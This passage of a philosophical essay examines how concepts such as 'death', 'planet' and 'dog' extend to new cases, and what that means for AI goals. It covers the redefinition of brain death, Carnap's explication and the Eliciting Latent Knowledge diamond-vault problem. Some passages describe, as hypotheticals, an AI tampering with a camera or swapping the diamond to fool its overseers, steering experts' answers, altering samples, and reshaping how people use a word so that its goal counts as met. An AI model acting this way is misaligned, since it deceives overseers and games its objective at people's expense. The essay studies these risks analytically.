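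Europeans also came to use one word for two minerals, though in a different way. According to the American Museum of Natural History's *"Jade" By Any Other Name*, the word came from a Spanish phrase for a "stone of the loin", an amulet from the Americas that people wore against colic. A French printer got the phrase wrong, and Europeans later applied the name to carvings from China. The chemist Augustin Damour's analysis in 1863 showed that jade was two minerals, but people went on calling both of them jade.

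Levy isn't fully convinced. The Chinese do sometimes distinguish the two stones, and he asks how much the distinction matters to them. English speakers call koalas "bears" without believing that they are bears, and perhaps jadeite is "jade" in the same loose sense. His doubt about jade is reasonable, but there are other examples among gemstones. People first used "topaz" for a yellow stone and extended it to blue stones with basically the same structure, but they didn't extend "ruby" to stones that shared a ruby's structure and differed in colour. Someone who had promised in advance to follow the experts on structure would have applied "topaz" correctly but misapplied "ruby".

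Schloeder (2025), in *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?*, found a similar choice even in chemistry, which ought to be the best case for discovery. In 1913 the chemist Frederick Soddy reported that some substances were chemically inseparable although their atoms had different weights. One was Radium G, with an atomic weight of about 206.0, compared with 207.1 for ordinary lead. Soddy wrote that such substances should count as "lead". His colleague Alexander Russell had suggested that Radium G was a different element that nobody could separate from lead. For about a decade chemists used both descriptions, and Soddy alternated between them. They eventually settled on saying that one element can have several isotopes, apparently because this was more convenient.

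Schloeder argues that if the word "lead" had already covered Radium G, then one way of speaking was true and the other false, and chemists would have been careless not to ask which. He finds no sign of such a debate. But the chemists may not have been interested in words. They agreed about every weight and every reaction, so neither way of speaking would have led them to a false prediction. This makes their silence weaker evidence than Schloeder thinks, but it also makes it hard to say what a mistake would have been.

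The choice about isotopes also matters for the diamond maximizer. Chemists count carbon-14 as carbon because they decided to classify atoms by number of protons rather than weight. If they had followed Russell, a jeweller who defers to chemists might now say that a carbon-14 stone isn't diamond. Classifying by protons is a good choice because the number of protons predicts how atoms will bond. But a person who wanted diamonds in 1900 and deferred to future chemists would have been relying on a decision that chemists could have made differently.

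### New cases for the experts

Deference therefore moves part of the problem to the experts. When a case is new to everybody, they have to extend the concept themselves, and they may be no better at this than anyone else. A defender of deference can answer that experts still find hidden facts when there are any, as the metallurgist does with the pots, and that when there are none, they can make one choice for everyone, sometimes even by a vote, so that people don't each go their own way. This answer works well for lead, where almost nobody outside chemistry had a stake in the decision, but less well where people care about the result and disagree with the experts' reasons. A reviewer of LaPorte's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews observes that experts persuaded the public to stop calling whales fish, but left people's use of "jade" alone. The reviewer saw no benefit in persuading everyone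 that birds are dinosaurs, since most people don't need to keep up with evolutionary history when they talk about birds.

It also isn't clear who the experts on copying and uploading would be. A neuroscientist could report how much of a brain's structure a scan had preserved, and an engineer could report whether the copy was running correctly, but you could accept both reports and still not know whether the copy is your sister. Philosophers still disagree about that, and no obvious experiment would settle it, because a good copy would sincerely say she was your sister whichever side was right.

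The best reply is that the lack of experts may be temporary. There were no experts on the composition of water in 1750, and people who deferred to later chemists did well. Research on copying might also turn up facts that change people's minds, such as a part of the mind that scans always miss. But chemists earned their authority by predicting what substances would do, and people who know everything about a copying machine might make all the same predictions and still disagree about who survives it. It would be odd to let any of them decide for you whether to love the copy. The dog owner wouldn't let a geneticist decide whether to love her animal either. If a test showed that it was technically a kind of wolf, she would probably start calling it a wolf but keep feeding it.

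An artificial agent would need to know whom to defer to, and about what. *Empirical investigation of indexical externalism about "social-kind" terms* distinguishes three things a speaker can defer to: her community's use of a word, the judgment of experts, and the world as it is, which future science may describe differently. These can conflict. In 1996 some biologists concluded that guinea pigs aren't rodents, and according to Schloeder, current classifications count them as rodents again. An agent with the goal of protecting rodents would have stopped protecting guinea pigs in 1996 if it deferred to those biologists, kept protecting them if it deferred to ordinary speakers, and had to wait for more evidence if it deferred to the facts of ancestry.

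Experts also do not always have a category that matches the ordinary word. Weisberg (2006), in *Water is not H2O*, argues that chemists use several different terms where precision matters, and that none of them corresponds to "water" as most people use it. An agent that asked a chemist what "water" means might get several answers, and would have to know whether its designers wanted something to drink or something for a laboratory.

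Another difficulty is that the agent may become the expert. If designers tell it to defer to whoever knows most about a subject, it will defer to itself once it knows more chemistry than any chemist. They could tell it to defer to human chemists instead, but the agent might steer the chemists' answers by choosing the order of the cases, as in the story of Edwin and the aeroplane. It could even change the samples. In some experiments with versions of Twin Earth, people judged that words such as "water" and "salt" come to refer to a new substance after speakers have applied them to it for long enough. So if an agent replaced all the water with something cheaper and waited, it might eventually be right to call the replacement "water".

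People choose whom to trust without a formal rule. They argue about it, check credentials, and notice when a doctor's advice works, and an agent could learn a good deal from the record of how they do this. Experts can be familiar even when the case isn't, which also helps. To ask a chemist about a carbon-14 diamond, an agent needs a concept of a chemist that works for ordinary living chemists, and it can ask before it has changed them or the diamonds. Its designers could let it supply the facts about carbon-14 and let people say whether they wanted such diamonds. This would make the agent's own expertise less of a threat, but the agent would still have to recognise which questions were about facts and which were about what people wanted.

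## Can people decide by redefining the concept?

The third reply to the sceptic is that when a question is about what people want from a concept, they can settle it by choosing. If past use, analogy and expert knowledge all leave a case open, people can decide what the concept will cover from now on. No answer is already correct in such a case, but people can still choose badly, for example by adopting a definition that nobody can apply, or one that suits a few people and harms the rest.

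### Replacing an unclear concept

In the 1940s the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a method for making such choices, which he called explication. It replaces an unclear concept with a more exact one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, people first use examples to show which uses of the old concept they want to keep. For instance, the logician Alfred Tarski set out to replace "true" as it occurs in "true sentence", and ignored "true friend". Carnap judged a proposed replacement by four criteria:

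- **Likeness:** it preserves the uses that people wanted to keep.
- **Exactness:** it has clear rules of use.
- **Fruitfulness:** it helps people to state general laws, or connects with theories that already work.
- **Simplicity:** it is the simplest of the candidates that do equally well on the other three.

These are all matters of degree, and they can conflict. When biologists stopped counting whales as fish, they made the concept of fish more fruitful but less like the everyday one. A concept can also have several replacements for different purposes, none of which is the single correct one.

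Carnap's treatment of the word "confirm" is a good example. Suppose 1% of a doctor's patients have a rare disease, and a positive test raises a patient's probability of having it to 10%. Let H be the claim that the patient has the disease, and E the positive result. In one sense, E confirms H if P(H | E) > P(H), so the result confirms H because 0.10 is more than 0.01. In another sense, E confirms H only if P(H | E) is above some high threshold, such as 0.90, so the result doesn't confirm H. The philosopher Carl Hempel had found that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap showed that some of these assumptions were about the first sense and some about the second, so Hempel's conclusion no longer followed once people separated the two.

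Philosophers now usually call such work conceptual engineering. *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?* (Chalmers, 2020) defines it as designing, implementing and evaluating concepts. Herman Cappelen concentrates on repairing defective concepts, while Chalmers also includes building new ones. An engineer can attach the resulting concept to an old word or a new one. New words cause less confusion, but old words already matter to people. For example, civil unions could give same-sex couples some of the legal rights of marriage, but the term "civil union" didn't have the same power and associations as "marriage".

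### How people redefined death

The best-documented case is death. For most of history, doctors could treat a stopped heart as the end of life because the brain soon dies without blood, and breathing stops without the brain. Clinton (2025) recounts in *Defining Death Anew* how mechanical ventilators changed this in the middle of the twentieth century. A patient's brain could now permanently stop working while a machine kept her lungs moving and her heart kept beating. This was a case shift, and doctors had never had to apply the old concept to such a patient.

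In 1968, the Ad Hoc Committee of the Harvard Medical School, chaired by Henry Beecher, published *A Definition of Irreversible Coma*. Its aim was "to define irreversible coma as a new criterion for death". Doctors would look for a lack of brain-stem reflexes and unaided breathing, and a flat recording of the brain's electrical activity. The committee gave two reasons for the change: these patients were a great burden on their families, on hospitals and on others who needed the beds, and outdated criteria for death could cause controversy over obtaining organs for transplants.

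Both reasons concern what would follow from calling these patients dead. In 1968 American doctors had no generally accepted way to take a living patient off a ventilator, and no court established a family's right to ask for this until 1976. Surgeons also had to follow what is now called the dead donor rule, which forbids taking vital organs from living patients. The committee kept the rules about ventilators and organs and reclassified a group of patients as dead, though it could have proposed changing the rules instead.

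Surgeons had good reason to worry about the law. In May 1968 a team in Virginia removed the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man who had suffered a brain haemorrhage after a fall. They operated about twenty hours after he reached the hospital, without his family's consent. The family sued for wrongful death, and the surgeons won in 1972 on the grounds that Tucker was already dead when they operated.

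By then Kansas had passed the first law recognising brain death, in 1970, at the request of a university transplant programme. The law gave two definitions of death, one based on circulation and one on the brain, and it mentioned transplants. The legal scholars Alexander Capron and Leon Kass criticised it in 1972 because they thought it implied that there were two kinds of death, and that donors might be judged dead by a different standard from everyone else. They distinguished four levels of defining death: the basic concept, general bodily standards, the criteria doctors apply, and particular tests. They wanted legislators to fix only the standards, so that philosophers could keep arguing about the concept and doctors could keep improving the tests.

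Other states wrote their own laws, so a patient could be dead in one state and alive in another. In August 1980, the commission that drafts model laws for the states published the Uniform Determination of Death Act. Under the act, a person is dead if either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem, have irreversibly stopped. In a 1981 report, a presidential commission supported the act but deliberately avoided the deeper philosophical questions, because taking a position on them might have reduced support for the act. Clinton counts 37 states where the act is now law.

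Several people had proposed other definitions. The neonatologist Paul Byrne argued that lost functions might return, so only the destruction of the whole brain would show that a patient was dead. The philosopher Robert Veatch thought consciousness was essential to being human, so a person died when she lost it for good, even if her body could still breathe. The philosopher Elizabeth Linehan replied that treating a living person as a corpse is worse than treating a corpse as a living person, and that nobody can be sure a partly working brain has no consciousness. Here is how the main definitions classify three patients whose hearts are still beating:

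| Definition of death | No brain function, on a ventilator | No consciousness, reflexes or unaided breathing, but the brain still controls some hormones | Permanently unconscious, breathing unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart and breathing only | alive | alive | alive |
| Byrne's | alive, unless the brain is destroyed | alive | alive |
| The 1980 model law | dead | alive | alive |
| An option in a 2023 draft | dead | dead | alive |
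| Veatch's | dead | dead | dead |

All five definitions agree about someone whose heart, breathing and brain have all stopped for good and whose brain has been destroyed. Like the rules for "dog", they differ only when a case has some of the features but not others.

The neurologist James Bernat objected to the structure of the 1980 law. In his view, all death is the death of the brain, and a stopped heart is only evidence of it. He and two colleagues insisted that a standard work in every case, while the presidential commission was content with one that worked in nearly every case and that most people could accept.

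### The attempt to revise the law

The patients in the table's middle column later posed a problem. Doctors can't reliably test for every function of the brain, and *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* describes a proposal to let them declare death even when the brain still regulates hormones. American neurologists' guidelines already allowed this. In 2020 the Uniform Law Commission, which had written the 1980 law, began to revise it. One option in the 2023 draft required permanent coma, no unaided breathing and no brain-stem reflexes, and dropped the reference to all functions of the entire brain.

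The National Catholic Bioethics Center and the US bishops jointly objected that this would replace whole-brain death with partial brain death (NCBC and USCCB, 2023). The American College of Physicians wanted to keep the existing law with one clarification (*New ACP paper addresses ethical issues in determining death*, 2023). Other proposals would have dropped brain death altogether, or openly treated it as a legal fiction. The commission paused the work in September 2023. In *By Statute or by Common Law?* (2024), the drafting committee's leaders, Thumma, Weeks and Farahany, still described it as paused, and Clinton reports that the pause is indefinite.

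The word "irreversible" also caused difficulty, because what doctors can reverse depends on their equipment. In one method of organ retrieval, surgeons wait until a donor's heart has stopped and doctors have declared death, then restart blood flow to the organs but not the brain. If blood can flow again, it is hard to say that circulation had ended irreversibly. Defenders can answer that it had ended permanently, since nobody was going to restart it for the patient's sake. Stein (2026), in *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'*, reports that new guidelines for the procedure have not ended bioethicists' doubts. Smith (2026), in *New Organ Transplant Rule Allows Organ Procurement Surgeons to Cause Brain Death*, argues that the procedure breaks the rule against killing donors.

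Some families don't accept that brain death is death. In June 2026 the parents of a two-year-old girl who had nearly drowned were suing a Texas hospital to stop it from testing whether her brain had died. Ma (2026), in *A Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right to deny*, quotes a state legislator who supports the parents as saying that this is "not settled science". Part of the dispute is scientific, such as whether the tests can miss a function that might return. But people could agree completely about what a brain can still do and still disagree about whether the person is dead.

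*An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death* explains that New Jersey lets people with religious objections refuse a declaration of brain death. Their doctors must then determine death by heart and lung function. Of two patients in the same condition, one could therefore be legally dead and the other legally alive. Other governments still want one standard. *Centre asks states to ensure hospitals follow national guidelines for brain death* (Bajeli-Datt, 2026) reports that India's government hopes uniform certification will increase organ donation.

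Franklin and colleagues use death as their example of model splintering. They imagine a police AI that still defines death as a stopped heart, and so arrests heart surgeons for killing patients who will be walking the next day. Their remedy is to preserve as much of the old meaning as possible, which works well for the heart surgeons but less well for patients on ventilators, because Byrne, Veatch and Bernat each preserved a different part of that meaning. The 1980 law prevailed largely because it helped hospitals, protected surgeons and was acceptable to most of the organisations involved.

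### Voting on planets

Astronomers made a similar choice when much less was at stake. In *The Austerity Framework and Semantic Normativity*, Pinder (2018) describes how they found many rocky and icy objects with orbits and sizes similar to Pluto's. One of them, Eris, was more massive than Pluto. "Planet" had no accepted definition, so nobody could say whether astronomers had discovered a tenth planet. In 2006 they voted for a definition that excluded Eris and Pluto.

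By Carnap's criteria, the new concept of a planet was more exact than the old one but less similar to it, because the old one included Pluto. People who disliked the change could go on calling Pluto a planet without harming anyone. Hospitals can't leave disagreements about death unresolved in this way, because they have to either continue treatment or stop.

### Does a new definition change the subject?

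In 1963 the philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the problem people started with. For example, a woman might ask whether her husband, who is on a ventilator, has died. If the doctor says that he has, according to the state's definition, she could fairly reply that she wasn't asking about the state's definition.

Carnap replied that many such problems exist only because ordinary language is vague, so we lose nothing by replacing them with clearer questions. This is a good reply if the woman's question had no answer, but otherwise the doctor has avoided answering her.

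In *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control*, Cappelen replies that people can go on discussing the same topic even when a word comes to apply to different things. Astronomers redefined "planet" in 2006, for example, but few people would say they took up a new subject that year. Cappelen rejects other philosophers' view that a topic continues if the concept keeps its function, because people sometimes want to change the function too. He thinks a topic continues as a tree or a society does, through the connections between its earlier and later stages, and that speakers partly decide whether it has continued.

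Pinder finds this unhelpful to anyone worried about changing the subject. He compares it to telling an author who fears her article falls outside a journal's scope that the scope is negotiable. He also describes a checklist by the philosopher Peter Railton, on which a concept survives if it keeps its obvious truths, its typical examples and the conclusions people draw from it. The concept of death meets these conditions fairly well, since corpses are still dead, the dead still leave their property to their heirs, and doctors still stop treating them.

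But the Harvard committee changed the criteria partly so that people could draw some of these conclusions about patients in irreversible comas. Using the conclusions as evidence that "death" still means the same thing would be circular. People thought it was acceptable to take organs from the dead because the dead can't be harmed. Anyone who extends the permission to new patients therefore has to check whether those patients can be harmed, and can't settle that by redefining "death".

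Chalmers offers a simpler answer to people who coin a new word: they can admit that they are changing the subject and say that the new subject is worth discussing. Legislators could have kept the existing definition of "dead" and written separate rules for "irreversibly comatose" patients. That would have been more candid, but they would have had to defend taking organs from people who were not legally dead.

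### Can anybody control what a word means?

Cappelen also doubts that people can redefine words on purpose, for three reasons. What a word applies to depends partly on its history, which nobody can change. It also depends on how people use the word over long periods, which for an English word means billions of occasions. And nobody knows exactly how this use adds up to a meaning. So if "planet" now means what the astronomers voted for, they were somewhat lucky. Cappelen still thinks people should try to improve their concepts, just as they should try to reduce crime in Baltimore, even though any one person's ideas are unlikely to have much effect.

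Chalmers replies that changing how people use a word is usually enough. If everyone applies "marriage" to same-sex couples, it matters very little whether the word's history means that it still refers only to unions between a man and a woman. Pinder adds that once the astronomers had voted, they were right to follow their new definition whether or not they had changed the meaning of "planet".

These replies apply even more strongly to a law, because judges and hospitals can follow a statute's definition regardless of what "dead" means in ordinary English. Legislators have much less control over what families believe, as the Texas lawsuit shows.

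Like the legislators, the designers of an artificial agent can set a definition without waiting for other English speakers to adopt it, in their case by writing it into the agent's goal. However, Cappelen's second reason might not apply to the agent itself. An AI system that wrote a large share of what people read could influence the use of a word far more than any human speaker can. If its goal depended on what people call "death", changing how people use the word might be easier for it than saving lives.

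### Can a definition save anyone?

Olson (1997), in *Relativism and Persistence*, raises a more basic objection. He argues that our words don't have "magical powers", against philosophers who say that a person might count as surviving a strange event if we spoke differently about it. In his example, a machine takes all of Jane's atoms apart, and new atoms come together elsewhere in the same arrangement. A woman whom people call Martha steps out. The Rongovians say that Jane has survived and is Martha, while the Sylvanians say that Jane is dead. An hour later, Martha is asleep. The Rongovians say that Jane is asleep too, and the Sylvanians say that she isn't. If they are talking about the same Jane, it is hard to see how both could be right.

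Olson considers three ways to make their statements consistent, each of which has a high price:

- **There are no people, strictly speaking.** Suppose new soldiers gradually replace everyone in an army. American law might count it as the same army and Canadian law as a new one, and both could be right if "army" is just a convenient way to talk about soldiers. But someone who says the same about people has to deny that she exists.
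- **Survival is relative to a standard, as being tall is.** Jane and Martha are then one person by Rongovian standards and two by Sylvanian standards. We would have to give up the idea that they simply are, or simply are not, the same being.
- **The name "Jane" refers to different beings.** One ended in the machine, and another, who shared her body until then, carried on. But there are countless possible standards, so countless people would be sitting in your chair, and you could not tell which of them you were.

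New Jersey's law raises the same problem outside fiction, because it seems to make a patient's survival depend on her religion. The most natural defence is that only her legal status depends on it. Clinton distinguishes biological death, a gradual process in the body, from death as a legal and social status, which changes a person's rights at a particular moment. A legislature can choose when the status begins, even differently for different patients, but it can't choose when a body stops working or whether anyone is still there to feel pain. In 1978 the philosopher Richard Roelofs similarly thought that people could decide whether to treat brain death as death without deciding whether it really is death.

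Another defence relies on vagueness. If Jane's survival is a borderline matter, as Parfit thought some cases are, people who sharpen the word "survive" aren't claiming any magical power. Olson accepts that this could remove the contradiction. But then "she survived" and "she died" were equally right and equally wrong before anyone chose between them, and the choice makes no difference to what happened to her.

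Olson's objection therefore limits the third reply. People can decide how to treat someone whose survival is an empty question, but if there is a hidden fact, such as a soul or the end of an organism, a new definition may only conceal a death. A company that ran copies of its customers could write in every contract that the customers had survived, but if animalism were true, this would not save any of them. People need to look for such facts before they choose, and they may have to choose without knowing whether they missed one.

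### What an agent would have to copy

Suppose an engineer in 1900 had built an agent to prevent deaths and could read everything in people's minds. She would have learned that a man whose heart had stopped for good was dead, but she would probably not have found an answer for the patient on a ventilator. Byrne, Veatch and Bernat knew far more about such patients than anyone did in 1900, and they still disagreed about how to define death. If there was no hidden fact for them to find, the 1980 definition was not already in anyone's mind. People created it under pressure from hospitals and courts, and they could have created a different one.

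This changes what the human case is evidence of. Turner and Pope pointed to people as minds whose values are about real things. That still seems right for the clear cases. But when people settle a case by choice, they have a procedure for extending the concept, and there may be no fixed target already in the mind for an agent to find. The agent would need access to either the procedure or the values that guide it.

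An agent that uses the procedure has to bring new cases to people and wait, which can be slow. The model law came twelve years after the Harvard report, and the later revision stopped after three years without an agreement. The outcome can also depend on who takes part. A transplant programme asked for the Kansas law, and the patients the law applied to could not speak for themselves. But people noticed the faults in that law and improved on it, which would have been harder if a powerful agent had already acted on the first version everywhere.

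If the agent chooses the new definition itself, it needs the right values, because the old concept is compatible with too many definitions. An agent that scored well for reporting few deaths could adopt Byrne's definition and keep thousands of bodies on ventilators. An agent that wanted to free hospital beds could adopt Veatch's. The alignment researcher Alex Flint also argues that how one adjusts a concept depends on one's values. Even the right values might not determine a single definition. Bernat and the presidential commission both wanted a good law but disagreed about whether it mattered more to cover every case or to win wide support.

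People's values also depend on concepts, such as harm, burden and consent, that can become unclear. Carnap expected people to replace concepts one at a time, which lets them rely on the others. In 1968 nobody doubted what a family or a hospital bed was, or which patient was which. An agent that could copy people and rebuild their brains might make "death", "person", "family" and "consent" unclear all at once, leaving people with fewer settled concepts for deciding how to redefine any of them.

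## Is it enough to know where a concept stops working?

If an agent never copied anyone or rebuilt a brain, "person" and "death" would stay about as clear as they are now. So its designers may only need a concept that works in familiar cases, provided the agent recognises where those cases end and stays within them. The sceptic's objection would then be much weaker, because the concept wouldn't have to work anywhere else.

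### Concepts with a third answer

A partial concept gives the answer yes or no in some cases and leaves the rest undecided. The three features of dogs show one way to build one. Sixty-four rules for using the word "dog" fit everything anyone has seen. Instead of picking one of them, a designer could consult them all:

- If all 64 rules give yes, the answer is yes.
- If all 64 give no, the answer is no.
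- Otherwise the case is undecided.

Something with all three features is then a dog, something with none isn't, and the six mixed cases, including the convincing robot, stay undecided. This partial concept never gives a wrong answer, whichever of the 64 rules is right. It also makes no mistake if the mixed cases have no right answer.

A planner, the part of an agent that searches for actions with good results, can do a lot with a concept whose limits are known. If its goal is to find someone a dog, it can choose an ordinary one from a shelter without deciding whether a robot could be a dog. A reader of *Implications of automated ontology identification* gave another example. People who want a future in which nobody is burning in a volcano only have to reach one where this is clearly true, and they can do so without deciding whether every possible arrangement of molecules is a person.

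This works less well when the unclear case already exists. Suppose the goal is that no person suffers, the concept of a person doesn't settle whether chimpanzees count, and a chimpanzee is in pain. The planner could ensure that the goal is clearly met either by treating the chimpanzee or by killing it.

The agent also has to learn a suitably narrow concept. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates this with a category that includes 3, 5, 13 and 19 but not 4, 14 or 28. The simplest guess is "all odd numbers". "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is more cautious and accepts nine numbers, and "primes from 3 to 19" accepts seven. A learner that accepts only the four confirmed numbers takes no risk, but it hasn't learned anything beyond its examples. The boundary Arbital proposes is simple and also accepts as little as possible.

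The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) doubted that this kind of caution solves the hard part. He was discussing an AI that has to make a safe burrito, though nobody has shown it every poison to leave out. He argued that if designers had a test that could identify a proper burrito when run for long enough, an agent able to learn "definitely a burrito" would do so anyway, because it would score well by making such burritos. He felt hopeless about the other case, in which designers have no such test and simply hope that the AI generalizes as they intended.

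A planner's search makes small errors more serious. Suppose it considers a million plans, of which 50 clearly achieve the goal, and its partial concept accepts all 50. Suppose the concept also wrongly accepts one in every 10,000 of the others, which is about 100 plans. A plan chosen at random from the accepted ones would then be bad two times out of three, although the concept is right about 99.99% of all plans. (These numbers are invented.)

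### One more case at a time

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a version of the problem that many researchers have since worked on. An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A program called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the AI carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond.

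The designers therefore want a second program, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on cases that people understand, but at least two reporters could do equally well on those cases. One translates the predictor's calculations about the vault into answers. The other gives the answer a person would believe after watching the video, so it is wrong whenever a plan would fool people. Christiano and colleagues asked only for honest answers to straightforward questions and set aside philosophically difficult ones.

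In 2022 Alex Flint and his co-authors replied with *Implications of automated ontology identification*. They supposed that someone had an automatic method for finding reporters from a limited set of examples, and worked out what would follow. The examples come from an "easy set" of cases that people can recognise as easy and answer perfectly. The method has to meet two requirements:

- **Safety:** the reporter never answers yes when the true answer is no. It may answer no when the true answer is yes, so its "no" can mean "not sure".
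- **Generalization:** the reporter answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A reporter that memorised the easy cases and answered no to everything else would be safe but useless. One that answered at random would say yes to some new cases but wouldn't be safe.

A method that meets both conditions is surprisingly powerful. If two reporters are safe, accepting a case whenever either one outputs "yes" is also safe. People can then add the newly accepted cases to the easy set, train another predictor, find another reporter, and repeat.

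For example, suppose there are 100 possible plans for the vault, and 50 of them really do keep the diamond inside. People can confirm 20 of these for themselves. Each round adds at least one more:

| Rounds completed | True yes-cases covered | True yes-cases left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 |
| 1 | at least 21 | at most 29 |
| 10 | at least 30 | at most 20 |
| 29 | at least 49 | at most 1 |
| 30 | 50 | 0 |

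After at most 30 rounds, the correct answer is no for every plan that has not received a yes. Together, the cautious reporters now classify every plan correctly, even though nobody checked more than 20 yes-cases by hand.

In every round, the designers need a predictor whose internal calculations make at least one new yes-case simple to identify. If they can't find one after round 12, the process stops, perhaps with only 32 of the 50 cases covered. Flint and his co-authors thought it would be surprising if people ever ran out of such predictors completely, since they could keep adding sensors and giving predictors new things to predict.

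They found the result of this procedure so implausible that they took it as a reason to doubt that any such method exists. They thought a method with a safety guarantee would generalize either very far or not at all. They were looking for a proof that safe generalization from a narrow set of examples is impossible, but said they hadn't found one.

### Would the process get that far?

The bound of 30 rounds holds only if there are finitely many cases. *Implications of automated ontology identification* also gives the example of a reporter that decides whether a Hungarian essay is about astrology. A reader imagined an easy set containing only simple essays of fewer than 100,000 characters. A reporter could handle some slightly longer essays by deleting one blank space from the end, then two in the next round, and so on. It would make progress in every round, forever, without learning anything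 more about astrology.

In reply, Flint suggested requiring each round to solve a certain share of the remaining cases. If the share were 10%, fewer than 1% of the cases would remain after 44 rounds. This repairs the argument but makes the conclusion less surprising, because a method that can always solve a tenth of the remaining cases is obviously powerful.

Mistakes can also accumulate, because a realistic safety guarantee would fall short of certainty. If each of the 30 rounds had an independent 1% chance of adding a false yes, the chance of at least one would be about 26%. Flint proposed training several reporters on different sensors, such as cameras and microphones, and accepting only what they all accept. If their errors were independent, two reporters that were each wrong 1% of the time would both be wrong only 0.01% of the time. But a reader pointed out that the reporters could all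 fail on exactly the same cases, and that no two sensors are completely independent.

Several readers objected that repetition can't create information, so if the last reporter is right about the fiftieth case, the evidence must already have been in the original examples and the sensor data. Flint agreed, and replied that nobody knows how much evidence a narrow set of examples contains, so the 30 rounds might just be a long calculation that extracts it. I think the disagreement is really about how much evidence the examples contain, which surely differs between concepts. Twenty easy cases and a good model of the vault might well be enough to say where a diamond is, but no number of ordinary dogs would show whether a robot counts as a dog.

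Some safe generalizations also stop on their own before reaching every case. For instance, if a predictor reliably indicates that the diamond is in the left half of the vault, it follows that the diamond is in the vault. A reporter that generalized only through such logical consequences would go a little beyond its examples and then stop. So a safe method that generalizes at all can reach every case only if useful predictors never run out, and the two requirements don't guarantee that.

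### The mirror-imaged dog

If the process does stop, it should stop before the concept becomes unreliable. Flint and his co-authors argue that an automatic method couldn't recognise when to stop without already understanding human values, which purely factual examples were never meant to teach.

In Flint's best example, a robotic surgeon considers turning a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Afterwards the dog would seem healthy. But many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and a body built from one form can't use food built from the other. Nothing on Earth would nourish this dog, so it would starve. An owner who had never heard of handed molecules would be baffled, because even an autopsy would show normal organs.

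Suppose the plan turns the diamond in the vault into its mirror image. The diamond is still there, and nobody minds. Moving or rotating the dog is harmless too. So the designers can't define the harmful changes in purely geometrical terms. Flint argues that mirroring is dangerous for the dog and harmless for the diamond because of what people value in each.

The partial concept built from 64 rules also fails on the mirrored dog. The animal has dogs for parents, looks like a dog and behaves like one, so it satisfies all 64 rules, and anyone who relies on them will expect to keep it as an ordinary pet. The list of features omits the handedness of a dog's molecules because no dog had ever differed from the others in that way. Consulting every rule protects an agent when the listed features conflict, but not when a relevant feature is missing from the list.

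A very cautious agent could refuse to mirror anything. It would give up a harmless plan for the diamond, but it would save the dog. Flint accepted that such a refusal would be good, but he thought it would be hard to build without knowing a lot about human values. Designers could specifically ban mirroring, but they would then meet some other change they hadn't thought of. And the agent can't refuse everything new, because every dog is in some exact position that no dog has been in before.

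The plan is easy to reject if someone thinks to ask whether the dog will be able to eat. A good enough predictor could answer that question, so the agent already has the relevant fact. But the plan has countless other consequences, and the agent has to know which ones to mention.

I draw a weaker conclusion than Flint does. To mention the right fact, the agent needs to know that people care whether their dogs can eat. It doesn't need to know whether a mirrored dog that could live on specially made food would count as healthy, or whether making the food would be worth the trouble. Knowing which features matter to people requires much less information than knowing how to weigh them. The first is still knowledge of human values, and an agent that had learned only where diamonds are wouldn't have it.

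### The visiting pilot

*Implications of automated ontology identification* also gives a real-life example. The organisers of a paragliding event distinguished licensed from unlicensed pilots, for legal and practical reasons. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without the necessary licence. The organisers had little trouble accommodating the visitor, but they had several sensible ways to do it and chose according to their goals.

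A reader replied that a machine could have detected this case without any information about those goals. Every earlier pilot had been both licensed and experienced, or neither. A system that had learned from those examples could detect that this pilot had one feature without the other and decline to give a verdict. Machine-learning researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. It requires some assumption about which features are relevant. If the earlier unlicensed pilots were named John, Sarah and Kelly, the system has to assume that their names are irrelevant.

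Flint agreed that designers want something like this, but he thought the detection had to be relative to human values, as the dog example shows. Both seem right about their own examples. The organisers could easily see a mismatch between licences and experience because they already kept track of licences and knew that experience mattered, whereas nobody was keeping track of the dog's handedness.

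The same reader mentioned that programs that generate pictures of faces produce new ones and seldom produce anything that isn't a face, so they seem to generalize safely. Another reader answered that a program can be good at making faces but poor at recognizing them, and that people can find pictures that such a program scores highly but that look nothing like a face. This matters for a planner, which searches for whatever its evaluator scores highly. It may be safer to have an agent produce plans similar to those people have already approved than to let it search all possible plans for one that passes a test.

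The pilot also shows a limit of staying inside the familiar range. Even an agent that avoids creating strange cases can't prevent other people from bringing them. If the organisers had declined to decide, the visitor would have stayed on the ground, which was one of the options they were deciding between.

### Clear cases that nobody can inspect

Flint told one sceptical reader that anyone who rejects the argument must deny the safety requirement, the generalization requirement, or the assumption that every case has a true answer. The reader was willing to deny the last. If a machine takes the diamond apart molecule by molecule and reassembles it, there may be no fact about whether it is the same diamond, which is the kind of indeterminacy Parfit described. A good reporter could then answer "ambiguous". It would need to recognise easy cases, solve some hard but unambiguous ones, and leave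 the rest.

Another reader thought the argument changes its subject halfway through. Flint and his co-authors begin with a set of cases in which the question has an objective answer. They explicitly allow a method to reject questions that are too imprecise, such as whether the diamond is "in the vault" after someone has ground it to dust and left the dust there. But when they argue that the method would need to understand human values, they are thinking of deeply unfamiliar situations in which the meaning of the question is in doubt. The method never had to answer the question in such situations if the set excluded them, and if the set included them, there was little reason to assume that useful predictors could be found for all of them.

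I think this is the most damaging of the objections, and it removes the paradox. The best answer is that a practical problem remains, because someone has to keep the doubtful cases out of the set, and this takes the same ability to recognise a concept's limits that the designers hoped to automate.

That problem may be smaller than it sounds, because a case can be hard for people to inspect without being unclear:

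| | People can inspect the case | People can't inspect it |
|---|---|---|
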